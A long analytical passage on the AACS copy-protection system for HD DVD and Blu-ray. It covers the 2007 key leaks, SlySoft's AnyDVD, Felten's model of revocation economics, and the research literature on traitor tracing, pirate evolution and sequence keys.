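AACS LA also tried to remove the February key from the web. On 17 April its lawyers began sending notices citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against tools that bypass copy protection. On 1 May Digg, a site whose users voted on news stories, complied by deleting posts containing the key. Users then filled the site with it, and Digg reversed its decision. By the end of that week a Google search found almost 700,000 pages containing the key. *AACS Diggs a hole* (Healey, 2007) compared the episode with the film industry's campaign in 1999 and 2000 to keep DeCSS off the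 web. Even the owner of Blu-ray.com, a supporter of the format, criticized the notices, according to IT Pro's *Blu-ray copy protection group criticised over hack*.

The letters started nine weeks after the key was published and five weeks before discs that it could not open went on sale. Even if every site had complied, the letters would have protected only films already in the shops, and the people most likely to write copying tools had known the key since February.

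### Discs that were open before they went on sale

The version 3 discs were due in shops on Tuesday, 22 May 2007. Some customers received them early and confirmed that the leaked keys, revoked through the key tree, no longer worked. But on 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying program AnyDVD to open the new discs. TV Technology's *Latest AACS copy protection for HD home video already cracked* reported a demonstration on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy.

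According to Princeton CITP, SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had revoked all the public ones. AACS LA can revoke only the keys it knows about, so an attacker with a spare key can open a new block immediately, however quickly AACS LA issues it.

SlySoft had a commercial reason to keep going, because its customers were paying for a program that worked on new films. It charged $79 for AnyDVD HD, according to CDRinfo. By December 2007 the Electronic Frontier Foundation had concluded, in its slides for the Chaos Computer Club talk, that SlySoft was breaking media key blocks faster than AACS LA could update them. Engadget described version 7 as an attempt at "proactive renewal", the scheduled replacement of shared keys. SlySoft supported version 7 before the discs Engadget was expecting came out, and Engadget reported no interruption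 for SlySoft's users.

Some press reports in April 2007 wrongly claimed that a modified Xbox 360 HD DVD drive had already made revocation irrelevant. Readers of the Princeton blog pointed out that such a drive lets any program read the Volume ID, but the program still needs keys that work with the new Media Key Block.

Blu-ray studios could also add BD+, a separate protection layer in which the player runs a small program from the disc. An analyst had predicted that BD+ would not be broken for ten years. Sui reports that on 7 November 2007, about five weeks after the first BD+ discs went on sale, SlySoft released a version of AnyDVD that could copy them.

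### Felten and Halderman's model

Edward Felten and Alex Halderman, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the blog series, had predicted much of this in early 2007. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* contains Felten's model of the contest, which has two variables:

- C is the average time an attacker needs to compromise a new player.
- L is the commercial lifetime of a disc. The revenue a disc earns because of its protection is highest at release and then declines exponentially, so that after L days about 63% of it has come in.

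The model assumes that compromises arrive at random, with the same chance every day. When the attacker uses a compromised player, every disc already on sale loses the rest of its protected revenue. The authority then blacklists that player, and later discs are safe until the next compromise.

Suppose the attacker uses each compromise immediately. If the next one comes T days after a disc's release, the disc has earned 1 − e^(−T/L) of its protected revenue. Since T is exponentially distributed with average C, the average share is

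1 − (1/C) / (1/C + 1/L) = C / (C + L).

Felten found that the attacker does best by waiting a while after the last blacklisting before using a new compromise, because there are then more discs to open. The studios' share is still approximately C/(C + L). He had no good data for C or L but expected C to be a matter of weeks and L a matter of months. If C is three weeks and L is 90 days, the studios keep 19% of the revenue they would earn with perfect protection.

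This is optimistic for the studios, because in the model a blacklisting protects all discs released after it. In reality discs kept coming out with the old block for months. Call this delay D, and suppose, generously, that the attacker only starts on the next player once the new discs are out. A full cycle then lasts C + D days on average, and only discs released during the C days are protected when they go on sale. The share of discs protected at release is C/(C + D), and the share of revenue kept is

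C/(C + D) × C/(C + L).

In the first round, D was 100 days, counted from the February processing key to the version 3 discs. It was longer in the next rounds. Version 4 came out about five months after SlySoft opened version 3, and version 8 came out about four and a half months after version 7 was opened. The gap between versions 4 and 7 was more than five months, although candela's collection includes a version 6 that may have come in between.

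| Time to break a new player (C) | Delay (D) | Discs protected when released | Protected revenue kept, if L is 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months, as for version 1 | 100 days | 71% | 51% |
| 3 weeks | none | 100% | 19% |
| 3 weeks | 30 days | 41% | 8% |
| 3 weeks | 100 days | 17% | 3% |
| 2 weeks, as for version 4 | 150 days | 9% | 1% |
| zero, as for versions 3 and 8 | any | 0% | 0% |

Cutting the revocation delay from 100 days to 30 raises the studios' share only from 3% to 8%. Making players take longer to break helps more, because C appears in both fractions. Sui similarly argued that if attackers need only a few months to extract new keys, a pirated copy will appear within a few months of the film's release, however short the revocation cycle is.

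The percentages are rough, because L is a guess and C has only five measured values. SlySoft's stockpiling also violates the assumption that compromises arrive at random. The model probably overstates the damage, since it treats a disc's protection as earning nothing once anyone can copy the disc, although many buyers would never try. Felten also warned that the revenue due to protection could be negative, because AACS puts off honest buyers. He and Halderman could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS rejected the video cards.

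### Where the 146 days went

Sui dates the first extraction to 27 December 2006, 146 days before version 3 discs went on sale on 22 May 2007. Sui cites the interim license then in force, which gave player makers 90 days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys. If the makers got the full 90 days, the notice went out by 21 February. Replicators reportedly switched to the new block for discs mastered after 23 April. The February and April dates divide the delay roughly as follows.

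| Stage | Dates | Days | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the leak and deciding what to do | 27 December – 21 February | 56 | commercial and organizational |
| Rebuilding the player software | 21 February – 6 April | 44 | technical, within the notice period |
| Updating honest users before the changeover | 6 – 23 April | 17 | commercial, within the notice period |
| Mastering, pressing and shipping discs | 23 April – 22 May | 29 | industrial |

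Detection was quick in this case because the attackers announced their results on a public forum. It is harder when a company like SlySoft hides its keys inside a program.

AACS LA took longer to decide how to respond. On 18 January, KESQ's *Hacker attacks DVD protection* (2007) quoted its chairman, Michael Ayers, as saying the group was "still evaluating" its response. CDRinfo reported that when AACS LA confirmed the attack later that month, Ayers told reporters it had not ruled out any response.

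Halderman described a reason why waiting could be sensible. If an attacker keeps a player's device keys private and publishes only the title keys of some films, revoking the device keys removes the attacker's reason to keep them secret. The attacker may then publish them, which would let anyone decrypt every older disc. The authority may therefore prefer to tolerate occasional leaks of title keys. This could explain AACS LA's caution in January, when only title keys were public, but not after 24 February, when the device keys were public too. Ray Cromwell, a commenter on the blog, offered the simpler explanation that AACS LA and its partners had probably not yet worked out who should investigate a leak, whom to call and what to do next.

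The 90-day notice was a contractual rule. Richard Doherty, a Microsoft director closely involved with AACS LA, said that it could technically "revoke overnight" and that the notice gave makers time to repair their products and get the patches to users (DVDBack23, 2007, *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*). Felten agreed that the repair was the slow part. AACS LA could issue new keys quickly, he argued, but if the program around them stayed the same, attackers could repeat their earlier analysis and extract the new keys very quickly. A reader of his blog disagreed, arguing that commercial tools could disguise the software quickly and that the delay came from slow coordination between studios, software makers, replicators and AACS LA.

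Halderman estimated that even without a notice period, mastering discs and shipping them to shops would take at least several weeks, which fits the 29 days in the table. The studios also reportedly postponed some releases until the updated players were ready, to avoid selling discs that honest customers couldn't play.

On this division, half of the 146 days went to rebuilding the software and pressing the discs, which AACS LA could not have skipped. The other half went to deciding and to giving users time to update. The division depends on when AACS LA gave notice. If it did so in January, for example, it spent less time deciding and the makers had longer to rebuild. Inexperience can explain only part of the delay, since AACS LA was no faster in the later rounds.

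For a standalone player with its own key set, the only remaining delay would have been pressing and shipping discs, so AACS LA could probably have revoked it in little more than a month.

### Was delay the aim?

Doherty argued that the system had worked as designed. The attackers had found keys in a few badly protected programs, AACS LA had replaced them, and the technology remained intact. He compared the leak to someone leaving their house keys in the street, which is no reason to blame the lock. DVD's Content Scramble System, by contrast, was open to brute-force attack.

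He was right about the cryptography. Each new media key block excluded the keys that AACS LA knew were compromised, which the DVD system could never do. But revocation is worthwhile only if the new discs then stay protected for a while, and version 3 was broken before it went on sale. Doherty also pointed to the proactive renewal of keys as an answer to attacks on PCs. Less than a year later, SlySoft broke version 7 within days of its first appearance in shops, if not before.

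One reader of the Princeton blog thought AACS might exist mainly to protect staggered release dates in different countries. Another argued that the most it could do was stop anyone from making a copying program that never needed updating. On this view, revocation succeeds if it makes copying slow and inconvenient.

The record partly supports this defense. DeCSS needed to be written only once, while SlySoft had to keep finding new keys. People who relied on published keys sometimes waited about six months, as with version 9. But anyone willing to pay $79 could usually copy a film as soon as it came out, which is when protection is worth the most in Felten's model.

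## Publishing per-title keys instead of device keys

AACS LA has to find out which player an attacker has broken before it can blacklist that player. Felten's model leaves out this step and lets AACS LA blacklist a player as soon as an attacker has used it to open discs. An attacker who keeps the device keys private and publishes only the keys of individual films doesn't reveal which player was broken. AACS LA can see that somebody has broken a player, but it doesn't know which device keys to revoke.

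Security analysts described the problem before the first AACS disc went on sale. *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) said that revocation works only if content producers can trace a player from its output. *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts*, a later paper on the attack, calls a center that relies on ordinary tracing and revocation "entirely powerless" against it.

### What each key opens

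A player uses its device keys to obtain the title key in several steps, and a pirate can publish the key from any step. Keys from later steps open fewer discs and reveal less about which player they came from.

| Published key | Discs it opens | Does the user also need the Volume ID? | What AACS LA learns about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device keys | all discs made before AACS LA revokes the set | yes | the exact key set |
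| Processing key | all discs whose media key block has the matching entry | yes | the group of players that the entry serves |
| Media key | all discs that use that media key | yes | nothing |
| Volume key | copies with the same media key and Volume ID | no | nothing |
| Title key | copies encrypted under that title key | no | nothing |

A title key is 16 bytes long and the film it decrypts can fill a 25-gigabyte disc, so a published title key helps only people who have bought, rented or borrowed the disc. They also need unlicensed software, because AACS LA requires licensed players to use only the title keys and Volume IDs they read from the disc, and to discard them when the user removes the disc. On later discs with bus encryption, that software also needs a host certificate.

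One title key may open every copy of a film ever sold, unless the replicator chooses to vary the keys between copies.

Varying only the Volume ID achieves little. Copies with different Volume IDs have different volume keys, so a published volume key opens only some of them. But all these volume keys unlock the same title key, so the pirate can publish that instead. Honest customers may also lose out, since AACS LA warns that downloaded extras tied to a disc's Volume ID will work only with discs that share it.

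Varying the title key limits the damage. If a studio pressed a film in ten versions, each with its own title key, a pirate would need a disc of each version to open them all. The studio's costs would rise too, because a new title key changes all the encrypted data. Replicators encrypt the film before computing the hashes that identify a disc's contents, so each version would need its own hash table, pressing master and certificate signed by AACS LA. The pirate would publish 160 bytes instead of 16, and ten customers who already owned different versions could supply the keys without buying anything.

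### Key lists

The first published title keys came from the memory of PCs running WinDVD. In January 2007 Freedom to Tinker reported that websites claimed to have the title keys of about fifty HD DVDs, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon. At least some of the keys were correct. At one key per disc, all the keys together would have taken up about 800 bytes.

Digital Trends' *AACS High-Def DVD Copy Protection Cracked* reports that when AACS LA confirmed the leaks, Michael Ayers called their impact limited, partly because few high-definition films were available and the files were too large to share over the internet. File size limited the sharing of decrypted films, but it didn't matter to someone who had the disc and only needed its key.

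A list of per-title keys is cheap to compile. If fifty discs were a third of the catalogue, one copy of everything on sale would have cost about $3,750 at an assumed $25 a disc, and the contributors were probably buying many of these films anyway. Keeping the list up to date takes more effort, because someone has to get each new film and decrypt it with a player whose keys AACS LA hasn't revoked, whether after a leak or on schedule.

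Felten argued that pirates who wanted to do the studios the most financial harm should limit how many title keys they published. They could, for example, wait a fixed period after each film's release before publishing its key, as the studios wait before moving a film from cinemas to disc and then to television.

His model gives an idea of how long the wait would have to be. If pirates publish every title key N days after release, the studios keep 1 − e^(−N/L) of the revenue that depends on protection, where L is the commercial lifetime of a disc. The assumptions are the same as before: L is 90 days, breaking a new player takes three weeks, and revoked keys keep working on new discs for another 100 days. Revoking each broken player then saves about 3% of this revenue, the same share the studios would keep if pirates waited three days. Even if revocation took effect immediately, it would save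 only 19%, the same as if pirates waited 19 days.

If the pirates wait longer than that, AACS LA loses by revoking their player, even if they don't retaliate by publishing the device keys. Halderman expected attackers to work out how much AACS LA would tolerate and to release title keys at a rate just below that level. The exact numbers depend on guesses about L and about how quickly attackers can break players, but in January 2007 AACS LA was clearly better off not revoking, because the studios still had full protection on the two thirds of discs whose keys were not public.

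### Key servers

An attacker with a set of device keys can also offer keys on request. Halderman described a website where people upload a disc's header (the data a player needs to find the title key) and the site returns the title key. Cryptographers call such a service a decryption oracle. In *Efficient Forensic Analysis for Anonymous Attack in Secure Content Distribution*, Jin gave the example of a server that sells media keys on demand.

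The operator of an oracle doesn't need to buy any films, because the customers supply the headers. Pressing a film with several title keys doesn't help the studio, since the server can work out the key for whichever version a customer has. But AACS LA can pose as a customer and upload test headers to learn which device keys the server uses.

To avoid this, the operator can restrict who may submit headers. A safer option is to supply keys only for discs the operator has bought. AACS LA could then query the server as often as it liked and would receive only keys that any working player could have produced.

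SlySoft seems to have moved from building keys into its program to supplying them from a server. The version of AnyDVD that copied high-definition discs was on sale by 19 February 2007, according to TechPowerUp's *AnyDVD HD released* (2007). When SlySoft updated it in May to open the first discs that revoked keys, Princeton CITP expected AACS LA to identify the broken player by examining the program, which implies that the program contained the player's keys. CIO's *Blu-ray cracking software makers are giving up* reported that by 2016 some Blu-ray discs needed data from SlySoft's online database. A program that fetches each film's keys from a database doesn't need to contain device keys. If SlySoft filled the database from discs it had bought, AACS LA could not have identified the player by examining the program or by querying the server.

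In 2012 AACS LA argued against exemptions from the law on circumvention in its *Comments of the Advanced Access Content System Licensing Administrator LLC* to the US Copyright Office. It said that its system had resisted easy hacks because of its base technology and its power to revoke compromised keys. Tribbey wrote in *AACS LA Marks Legal Victory vs. SlySoft* that AACS LA had spent years changing encryption keys and that SlySoft had kept up with every change.

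These accounts are compatible because breaking new discs was so hard that few groups could do it quickly, but one was enough. Members of film-copying groups told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Groups Fear Release Delays After AnyDVD Shutdown*, that AnyDVD had almost no competition and that other tools usually took two to three months longer to open discs with updated protection.

### The costs for pirates and for AACS LA

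Naor and colleagues did not intend their scheme to stop pirates from running their own distribution channels. Their example of such a channel, a separate cable network, is expensive to build.

That limit is reasonable for a proof about which devices can decrypt a message, but it overstates how much data a pirate may need to distribute. People who use a published title key still get the film from the studio's disc, so the pirate only has to supply the 16-byte key.

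In 2012, AACS LA's specification still contained the prediction that such attacks would cost pirates more than building clones and expose them to more legal risk. AACS LA reasoned that the pirates would need an active server, which non-technical means might be able to stop.

Key lists need no such server. SlySoft's customers covered the cost of obtaining new films, breaking new players and running a database. VideoHelp lists a later price of $60 for a year of updates or $115 for life. Revocation probably helped sales. Each time AACS LA changed the media key block, free tools that relied on published keys stopped opening new films, and their users had a reason to pay for a program that could open them.

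The cost to the studios is harder to estimate. AACS LA called the harm "extremely high" and said that tens of thousands of people had downloaded the software in two years. A developer who called himself Peer replied that pirates were a very small part of AnyDVD's users, and that the developers had created it because they were tired of discs that wouldn't play. Neither side gave sales figures, and each had a stake in the answer. Even if Peer was right that few users were pirates, those few could do more damage by uploading films than thousands who only copied their own discs.

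AACS LA was right that SlySoft ran a legal risk, but the server was not the main cause. AACS LA first referred the company to the criminal authorities in 2007, when AnyDVD apparently still contained its keys. A court in Antigua did not convict the owner, Giancarlo Bettini, until February 2014. Tribbey gives the fine as $30,000 and CIO as $11,000. The figures agree if the fine was 30,000 East Caribbean dollars, Antigua's currency, at 2.70 to the US dollar. Even the higher figure equals the revenue from only 500 subscriptions at $60 a year.

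Bettini appealed, which suspended the penalty, and SlySoft carried on. In February 2016 AACS LA asked the US Trade Representative to put Antigua on a watch list for copyright violations, according to TorrentFreak's *Hollywood Escalates DVD Ripping Case to International Incident* (2016). SlySoft closed later that month, citing "recent regulatory requirements". TorrentFreak's *Popular Blu-Ray Ripping Software Shuts Down Following Legal Pressure* gave the request as a likely cause, though nobody confirmed it. A SlySoft employee also mentioned pressure from the US Department of Justice and other companies, according to Digital Digest's *Popular Blu-ray Ripping Tools Calls It Quits*.

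The closure threatened pirates more than any revocation had. In Felten's model, if film-copying groups had needed to wait two or three months for another tool, the studios would have kept 49% to 63% of the protected revenue from each newly protected disc, instead of 3%. Customers with paid licenses also lost the database that some of their discs required.

AACS LA took nine years to close SlySoft by non-technical means, and the closure lasted a little more than a week. SlySoft's developers lived in several countries and still had access to much of its infrastructure. Under the name RedFox, they released a new version of AnyDVD that supported new discs and connected to a new online database. RedFox operated from Belize with some equipment in Latvia, according to TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD is Back But Don't Call Us Pirates, Developer Says*, and existing licenses remained valid.

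RedFox lasted another eight years. In June 2024 its website and mail server became unreachable after someone removed the site's domain records. Ink, in *RedFox AnyStream and AnyDVD potentially shutdown*, passed on a report that there was no sign of enforcement action and no word from the developers. VideoHelp now lists the program as no longer existing. When a vendor that keeps its keys on a server disappears, its customers can lose access to them, but anyone who has copied a key list can go on using it.

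## Tracing a cloned player through the key tree, and pirate evolution

AACS LA can examine a cloned player, but it has nothing to examine when pirates publish title keys. Jin and Lotspiech, in *Unifying broadcast encryption and traitor tracing for content protection*, treat clones and anonymous redistribution as the two main styles of piracy. The key tree helps trace clones, while AACS relies on sequence keys to trace leaked content.

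AACS LA could take a clone apart and look for the keys, but pirates can make this difficult. Naor and colleagues noted that a tamper-resistant software tool shielded DeCSS, making it very hard to learn whose keys the program used. Their tracing method therefore treats the clone as a black box, feeding it specially made messages and observing only whether it decrypts them.

### Which group does the clone belong to?

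For a test, the tracer makes a media key block in which the first j entries contain random numbers and the rest contain the correct media key.

The clone works when no entries are random, but no player can work when all of them are, so the clone must fail at some point as more entries are made random. Suppose it still plays when the first six entries are random but fails when the first seven are. These two blocks differ only in the seventh entry. Without the key for the seventh subset, the clone could not tell a random number from the media key in that entry, so it would have behaved the same way both times. It must therefore contain secrets from a player in the seventh subset.

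The tracer can find this point by repeated halving. With 512 entries, nine tests are enough if the clone's behavior is consistent.

A pirate with keys from several players could make the clone choose among them at random, so that its success rate falls gradually. Let p_j be the probability that the clone decrypts when the first j of m entries are random. Since p_m is zero, the probability must drop by at least p_0/m at some entry. Naor and colleagues prove that the subset for that entry contains a player whose keys the pirate used, unless the pirate has broken the encryption. To find this entry, the tracer estimates the probability at the middle entry and continues in the half with the larger drop.

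These estimates have to be accurate to about 1/m, so the whole search can take on the order of m² log m test blocks. For 512 entries that is more than two million, ignoring constant factors. A tester can automate this for a program, but testing a hardware clone at three seconds per test would take almost three months.

A clone with several keys could also decrypt several entries and compare the results. The pirate could program it to refuse any block with a mismatch, since a mismatch would show that someone is testing the clone. Refusing doesn't help the pirate, because the refusals start at the first random entry for which the clone has a key.

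### Splitting the group

The subset the tracer finds may contain millions of players. The tracer replaces that subset's entry with entries for two smaller subsets, tests the clone again, and repeats this until one player remains.

This works only if every subset in the collection can be split into two (or any fixed number of) disjoint subsets of roughly equal size that also belong to the collection. Naor and colleagues call this the bifurcation property. The bifurcation value is the largest part's share of the original subset.

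In the complete subtree method, the tracer splits each subtree into the subtrees of its two children, so each part has half of the devices. In the subset difference method, the subset S(i,j) contains the devices below node i but not below node j. The tracer splits it into S(i,c) and S(c,j), where c is the child of i on the path to j. The split is least even when j is a grandchild of i, and the larger part then has two thirds of the devices. If j is a child of i, S(i,j) is a complete subtree and splits in half.

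In the eight-device tree with devices 2 and 5 revoked, the cover has two subsets, {0, 1, 3} and {4, 6, 7}. Suppose a pirate has built a clone from all the keys of device 6.

| Subsets in the test block | Subset the test implicates | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 3}, {4, 6, 7} | {4, 6, 7} | split into {4} and {6, 7} |
| {0, 1, 3}, {4}, {6, 7} | {6, 7} | split into {6} and {7} |
| {0, 1, 3}, {4}, {6}, {7} | {6} | revoke device 6 |

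Each list still covers every good device, so if the clone stops working at any stage, AACS LA can put that list on real discs without disabling any of them.

### How much longer the block gets

Every split adds an entry to the block, which grows to about t log(N/t) entries with t traitors. The complete subtree method needs as many entries even when the center already knows all the traitors. Subset difference needs at most 2t − 1 entries to revoke t known devices, so tracing by simple splitting would lose the method's main advantage.

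Naor and colleagues recover most of it by merging subsets. Only t of the subsets contain traitors, so the tracer can combine the others into larger ones. It must keep the two halves of a recent split apart until a test implicates one of them, or it could keep merging them and finding the same group again. There are at most t such pairs, and at most 3t − 1 further subsets cover everyone else, for a total of at most 5t − 1 subsets.

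For a thousand traitors among 2³¹ devices, this is 4,999 entries, still less than a quarter of what complete subtrees need.

Merging can make an old clone work again, because a new list may again include a subset whose key that clone has. Naor and colleagues therefore test all the clones found so far together in each round.

### What the method assumes

Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, in *Pirate Evolution* (2007), list the conditions for this kind of tracing. Besides treating the clone as a black box, the method assumes that:

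- the clone keeps no record of earlier tests;
- it doesn't lock itself when it detects a test;
- it decrypts normal content with at least some minimum probability, for example more than half the time.

The first two conditions are easy to meet for software, because the tester can run the program in a simulated computer and reset it after each test. A hardware clone might shut down permanently after a few failures, and the tester would then need many copies. A server that supplies keys on request meets neither condition, since the tester cannot reset it and the operator can log suspicious requests. The minimum success rate matters less, because few people would pay for a clone that fails on most discs.

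Even when all the conditions hold, the method may not identify the traitor. Suppose the pirate with device 6 puts only the key for {4, 6, 7} into the clone. After the first split, the clone has no key for either part and stops working. The tracer has found a block that disables the clone and that every good player can read, but knows only that the clone's key came from device 4, 6 or 7.

Naor and colleagues accept this as sufficient but acknowledge that it weakens the deterrent against leaking keys. AACS LA would also have no key set to revoke and might not know which maker to hold responsible for the flaw. The pirate still has the rest of device 6's keys.

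### Many clones from one stolen key set

Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu showed that a pirate can exploit this repeatedly. They call the attack pirate evolution and define it as a game:

1. The center creates keys for all devices, some of which it may already have revoked.
2. A leak gives the pirate the complete keys of t unrevoked devices.
3. The pirate releases a clone that decrypts current messages.
4. The center traces the clone and changes its messages so that neither this clone nor any earlier one works.
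5. The pirate releases a new clone that can read the changed messages, and the last two steps repeat until the pirate has no working keys left.

The pirate's score is the number of working clones, or generations, it produces. A pirate with the keys of t devices can always produce t clones by putting one device's full key set into each. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu call a scheme immune if no pirate can produce more than t, and susceptible otherwise.

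Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu prove that the simplest scheme, which has a separate entry for every unrevoked device, is immune to pirate evolution. Each device key belongs to one device, so disabling a clone always leaves the pirate with one fewer device. But the list of entries is far too long for a film disc. They suggest that an operator may reasonably accept some evolution, as a bank accepts a few fraudulent transactions.

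The complete subtree method is susceptible to pirate evolution because a device holds a key for every node on the path from its leaf to the root. With one stolen key set and no revocations, the pirate first releases a clone that contains only the root's key. The center splits the root's subtree in half, and the pirate releases a clone with the key for the half that contains the stolen device. The pirate can continue down the tree one level at a time. In a tree with 2³¹ devices the path has 32 nodes, so the center faces 32 clones, and only the last one identifies the device.

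A pirate with several stolen key sets gets one clone for each node on the combined paths. The order in which the pirate uses the sets doesn't change the total, but the positions of the devices do, because neighboring devices share most of their paths. If t devices out of N are spread as widely as possible, the pirate gets at least t log(N/t) clones. By direct count, ten devices give 295 clones when spread this way and 48 when they are next to each other.

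### Why the order matters in subset difference

Subset difference allows more generations because merging gives the pirate new large subsets. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu's example fits the eight-device tree. Device 7 is already revoked, and the pirate has the keys of devices 2 and 6. The table shows the subset whose key the pirate puts into each clone.

| Clone | Device 6 first | Device 2 first |
|---|---|---|
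| 1 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} |
| 2 | {4, 5, 6} | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | {6}, device 6 exposed | {2, 3} |
| 4 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | {2}, device 2 exposed |
| 5 | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {4, 5, 6} |
| 6 | {2, 3} | {6}, device 6 exposed |
| 7 | {2}, device 2 exposed | |

After the center revokes device 6, the remaining groups are {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. The center has no evidence against either, so it merges them into one subset, the whole tree minus devices 6 and 7. Device 2 can compute the key of this subset, so the pirate starts again near the top of the tree.

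If the pirate uses up device 2 first, the good devices no longer fit into a single subset. Device 6 is left in the small group {4, 5, 6}, so the pirate gets one fewer clone.

The difference can be much larger in a bigger tree. Suppose there are 2³¹ devices, one already revoked, and the pirate has the device next to it and another from the neighboring pair. If the pirate starts with the device next to the revoked one, the two key sets give 62 clones. In the opposite order they give 33, because exposing the device from the neighboring pair leaves the other in a group by itself.

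Under Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu's rule, the pirate first uses the device whose path branches off closest to the excluded node. If two paths are equally close, the pirate picks the device whose path has more of the other stolen devices branching off it.

If the pirate can steal devices in the most favorable positions in the tree, this strategy gives up to t log N generations from t stolen devices, for t up to log N. Larger leaks, up to several hundred thousand devices, still give about half as many generations per device. In a tree of 2³¹ devices, one stolen device can give 31 generations, and ten can give more than 300.

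### What this means for AACS

The figure of 31 applies if the center starts with one subset that contains everyone. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu also considered a tree divided from the start into 2⁸ parts of 2²³ players each, which reduces the figure to 23 generations per key set. Their *Encryption for Digital Content* (2010) gives this as the AACS case, with up to 230 clones from ten key sets, and adds that AACS's implementers had described such an outcome as a "nightmare".

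AACS's own parts probably hold 2²² players each, as a reader of Freedom to Tinker also said, but the pirate can still make 23 clones. The first can use the subset that contains the whole part except its unassigned place, and the other 22 can use successively smaller subtrees, down to the player itself.

Each of these clones needs only one processing key, so the pirate can post 16-byte keys one at a time instead of building a device.

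If AACS LA needed 100 days to respond in each round, as it did with the first processing key in 2007, a single stolen key set would last more than six years, and ten sets would last more than sixty. This estimate applies to a standalone player with its own keys. Software players share keys that expire after about 17 months, which leaves time for about five rounds.

AACS LA could also end the attack early by revoking every player in the suspect group, which would have shrunk to 4,096 players by the eleventh clone. But all but one of them would probably be innocent, and under its license AACS LA can revoke key sets only on specific grounds, which don't include sharing a subtree with a cloned player.

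### Splitting into smaller pieces

The attack takes many steps because the center halves the group each time. *Defending against the pirate evolution attack* (Jin, Lotspiech and Pehlivanoglu, 2010) proposed a defense for subset difference that reduces the number of generations but makes messages longer.

According to Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu's book, the defense increases the message overhead to about √n, where n is the number of players in the tree, and limits the pirate to two generations of clones. Groups of about √n players would produce these figures. Tracing the first clone identifies the group that contains the stolen player. The center then gives every player in that group a separate entry, so tracing the second clone identifies the player.

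The AACS tree allows several versions of this trade-off. The calculations below are for one stolen key set in a part of the tree with 2²² players, at 21 bytes per entry.

| How AACS LA splits | Clones per stolen key set | Extra data on each disc |
|---|---|---|
| in two, after each clone | 23 | less than 100 bytes, while tracing |
| into 2,048 pieces, after each clone | 3 | about 43 kilobytes, while tracing |
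| all 512 parts into 2,048 pieces from the start | 2 | 22 megabytes, always |

Existing players can already compute the keys of the smaller subsets, so none of these options requires new players. Even 22 megabytes is less than a thousandth of a 25-gigabyte disc.

Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu agreed that Blu-ray discs might have enough room for the longer block, but argued that the added length entirely cancels subset difference's advantage of short messages. That is true if AACS LA divides the block finely from the start. A complete subtree scheme could send the same block, and its players would store 23 keys instead of 253. The argument is weaker if AACS LA divides a group only after a clone appears, since the block then grows by 43 kilobytes for each active traitor and loses that extra length once the traitor is revoked.

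Smaller groups also help against a related attack, Pirates 2.0, which Billet and Phan described in 2009. In this attack, many traitors openly publish keys that they share with large groups of honest users, so each traitor stays anonymous. A key that only 2,048 players share gives a traitor much less anonymity. *Fighting Pirates 2.0* (D'Arco and Pérez del Pozo, 2011) proposes measures against some forms of this attack.

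Jin and colleagues wrote of their defense, "Our solution is deployed in AACS." Lotspiech and Jin worked on AACS at IBM, so they were in a position to know, but the statement doesn't establish when AACS LA started using the defense or how finely it divides the groups. The discs that researchers examined in early 2007 had only 512 entries, so AACS LA wasn't starting with small groups at that time. Examining later discs could settle both questions, because each media key block lists its subsets unencrypted.

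### Has any pirate used it?

None of the published accounts of attacks on AACS discussed here describes a pirate deliberately using one key set to make many different clones. The closest case is the spare key SlySoft held back until May 2007. But SlySoft was saving up separate players and using them one after another, which is possible against any scheme, even one immune to pirate evolution.

Hobbyists also published a series of processing keys between 2007 and 2009. If several of them came from the same player, the effect would have resembled pirate evolution. But AACS LA was also expiring shared keys on a schedule, which would explain why new processing keys were needed even if no one was attempting pirate evolution.

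Pirates had little reason to use the attack. In some rounds they broke another software player within weeks, and when they published title keys, AACS LA had no group to split. Pirate evolution would be more useful to a pirate who had opened one well-protected player and couldn't easily open another.

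## Sequence keys: giving different players different versions of a film

Without sequence keys, a leaked title key or film cannot be traced to its source, because every player gets the same key and the same pictures from a disc. With sequence keys, the studio chooses a few short segments of the film and puts several variants of each on the disc. The variants look identical to the viewer, but each has a different watermark (a hidden mark in the picture) and is encrypted with a different key. A player can decrypt only one variant of each segment, so the variants in a leaked copy, or the leaked keys that decrypt them, are evidence of which player they came from.

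Every disc has to carry all the variants, and a player's keys determine which ones it can use. A factory presses the same data onto every copy, so a studio can't sell every customer a different disc. It also can't rely on each player to add its own mark during playback. Jin and Lotspiech point out that an unauthorized copy usually means someone has broken a player, and a broken player may not mark its output.

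In a patent application for the scheme, Jin and Lotspiech explain why the studio should vary many short segments instead of one. If it made several hundred variants of a single scene, pirates might leave that scene out and hope viewers didn't mind. Jin and Lotspiech thought a pirated film with 15 important five-second scenes missing would be too annoying to have any commercial value. Viewers might tolerate the gaps in a free copy, though, especially if each lasted only two seconds, as in the design below.

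Pirates who publish keys have the same choice. The ordinary title key does not decrypt the varied segments, so they must accept gaps in the film or also publish the keys to one variant of each segment. BackupHDDVD, the program that first used published title keys, could not handle such discs, but according to Freedom to Tinker, it could easily be changed to download the extra keys. AACS LA could then work out which player those keys came from.

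### From a sequence key to a variant

AACS LA arranges the sequence keys in a matrix of 256 columns and at most 65,536 rows. Each player gets one 64-bit key from every column, which adds 2,048 bytes to the 4,048 bytes of device keys it must protect. Many players share each sequence key, but a player's full set is unique if its device keys are unique. Copies of a program that share device keys also share sequence keys, so AACS LA can trace a leak only to a key set that thousands of copies may use.

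The disc contains a sequence key block, which AACS LA makes in the same way as CPRM's media key block. A player uses it as follows:

1. It computes the media key, K_m, from the media key block, as it does for any disc.
2. It combines the media key with its sequence key for the block's first column, K_s, to get a media sequence key: K_ms = AES-G(K_m, K_s ‖ a constant). The sign ‖ means that one number follows the other.
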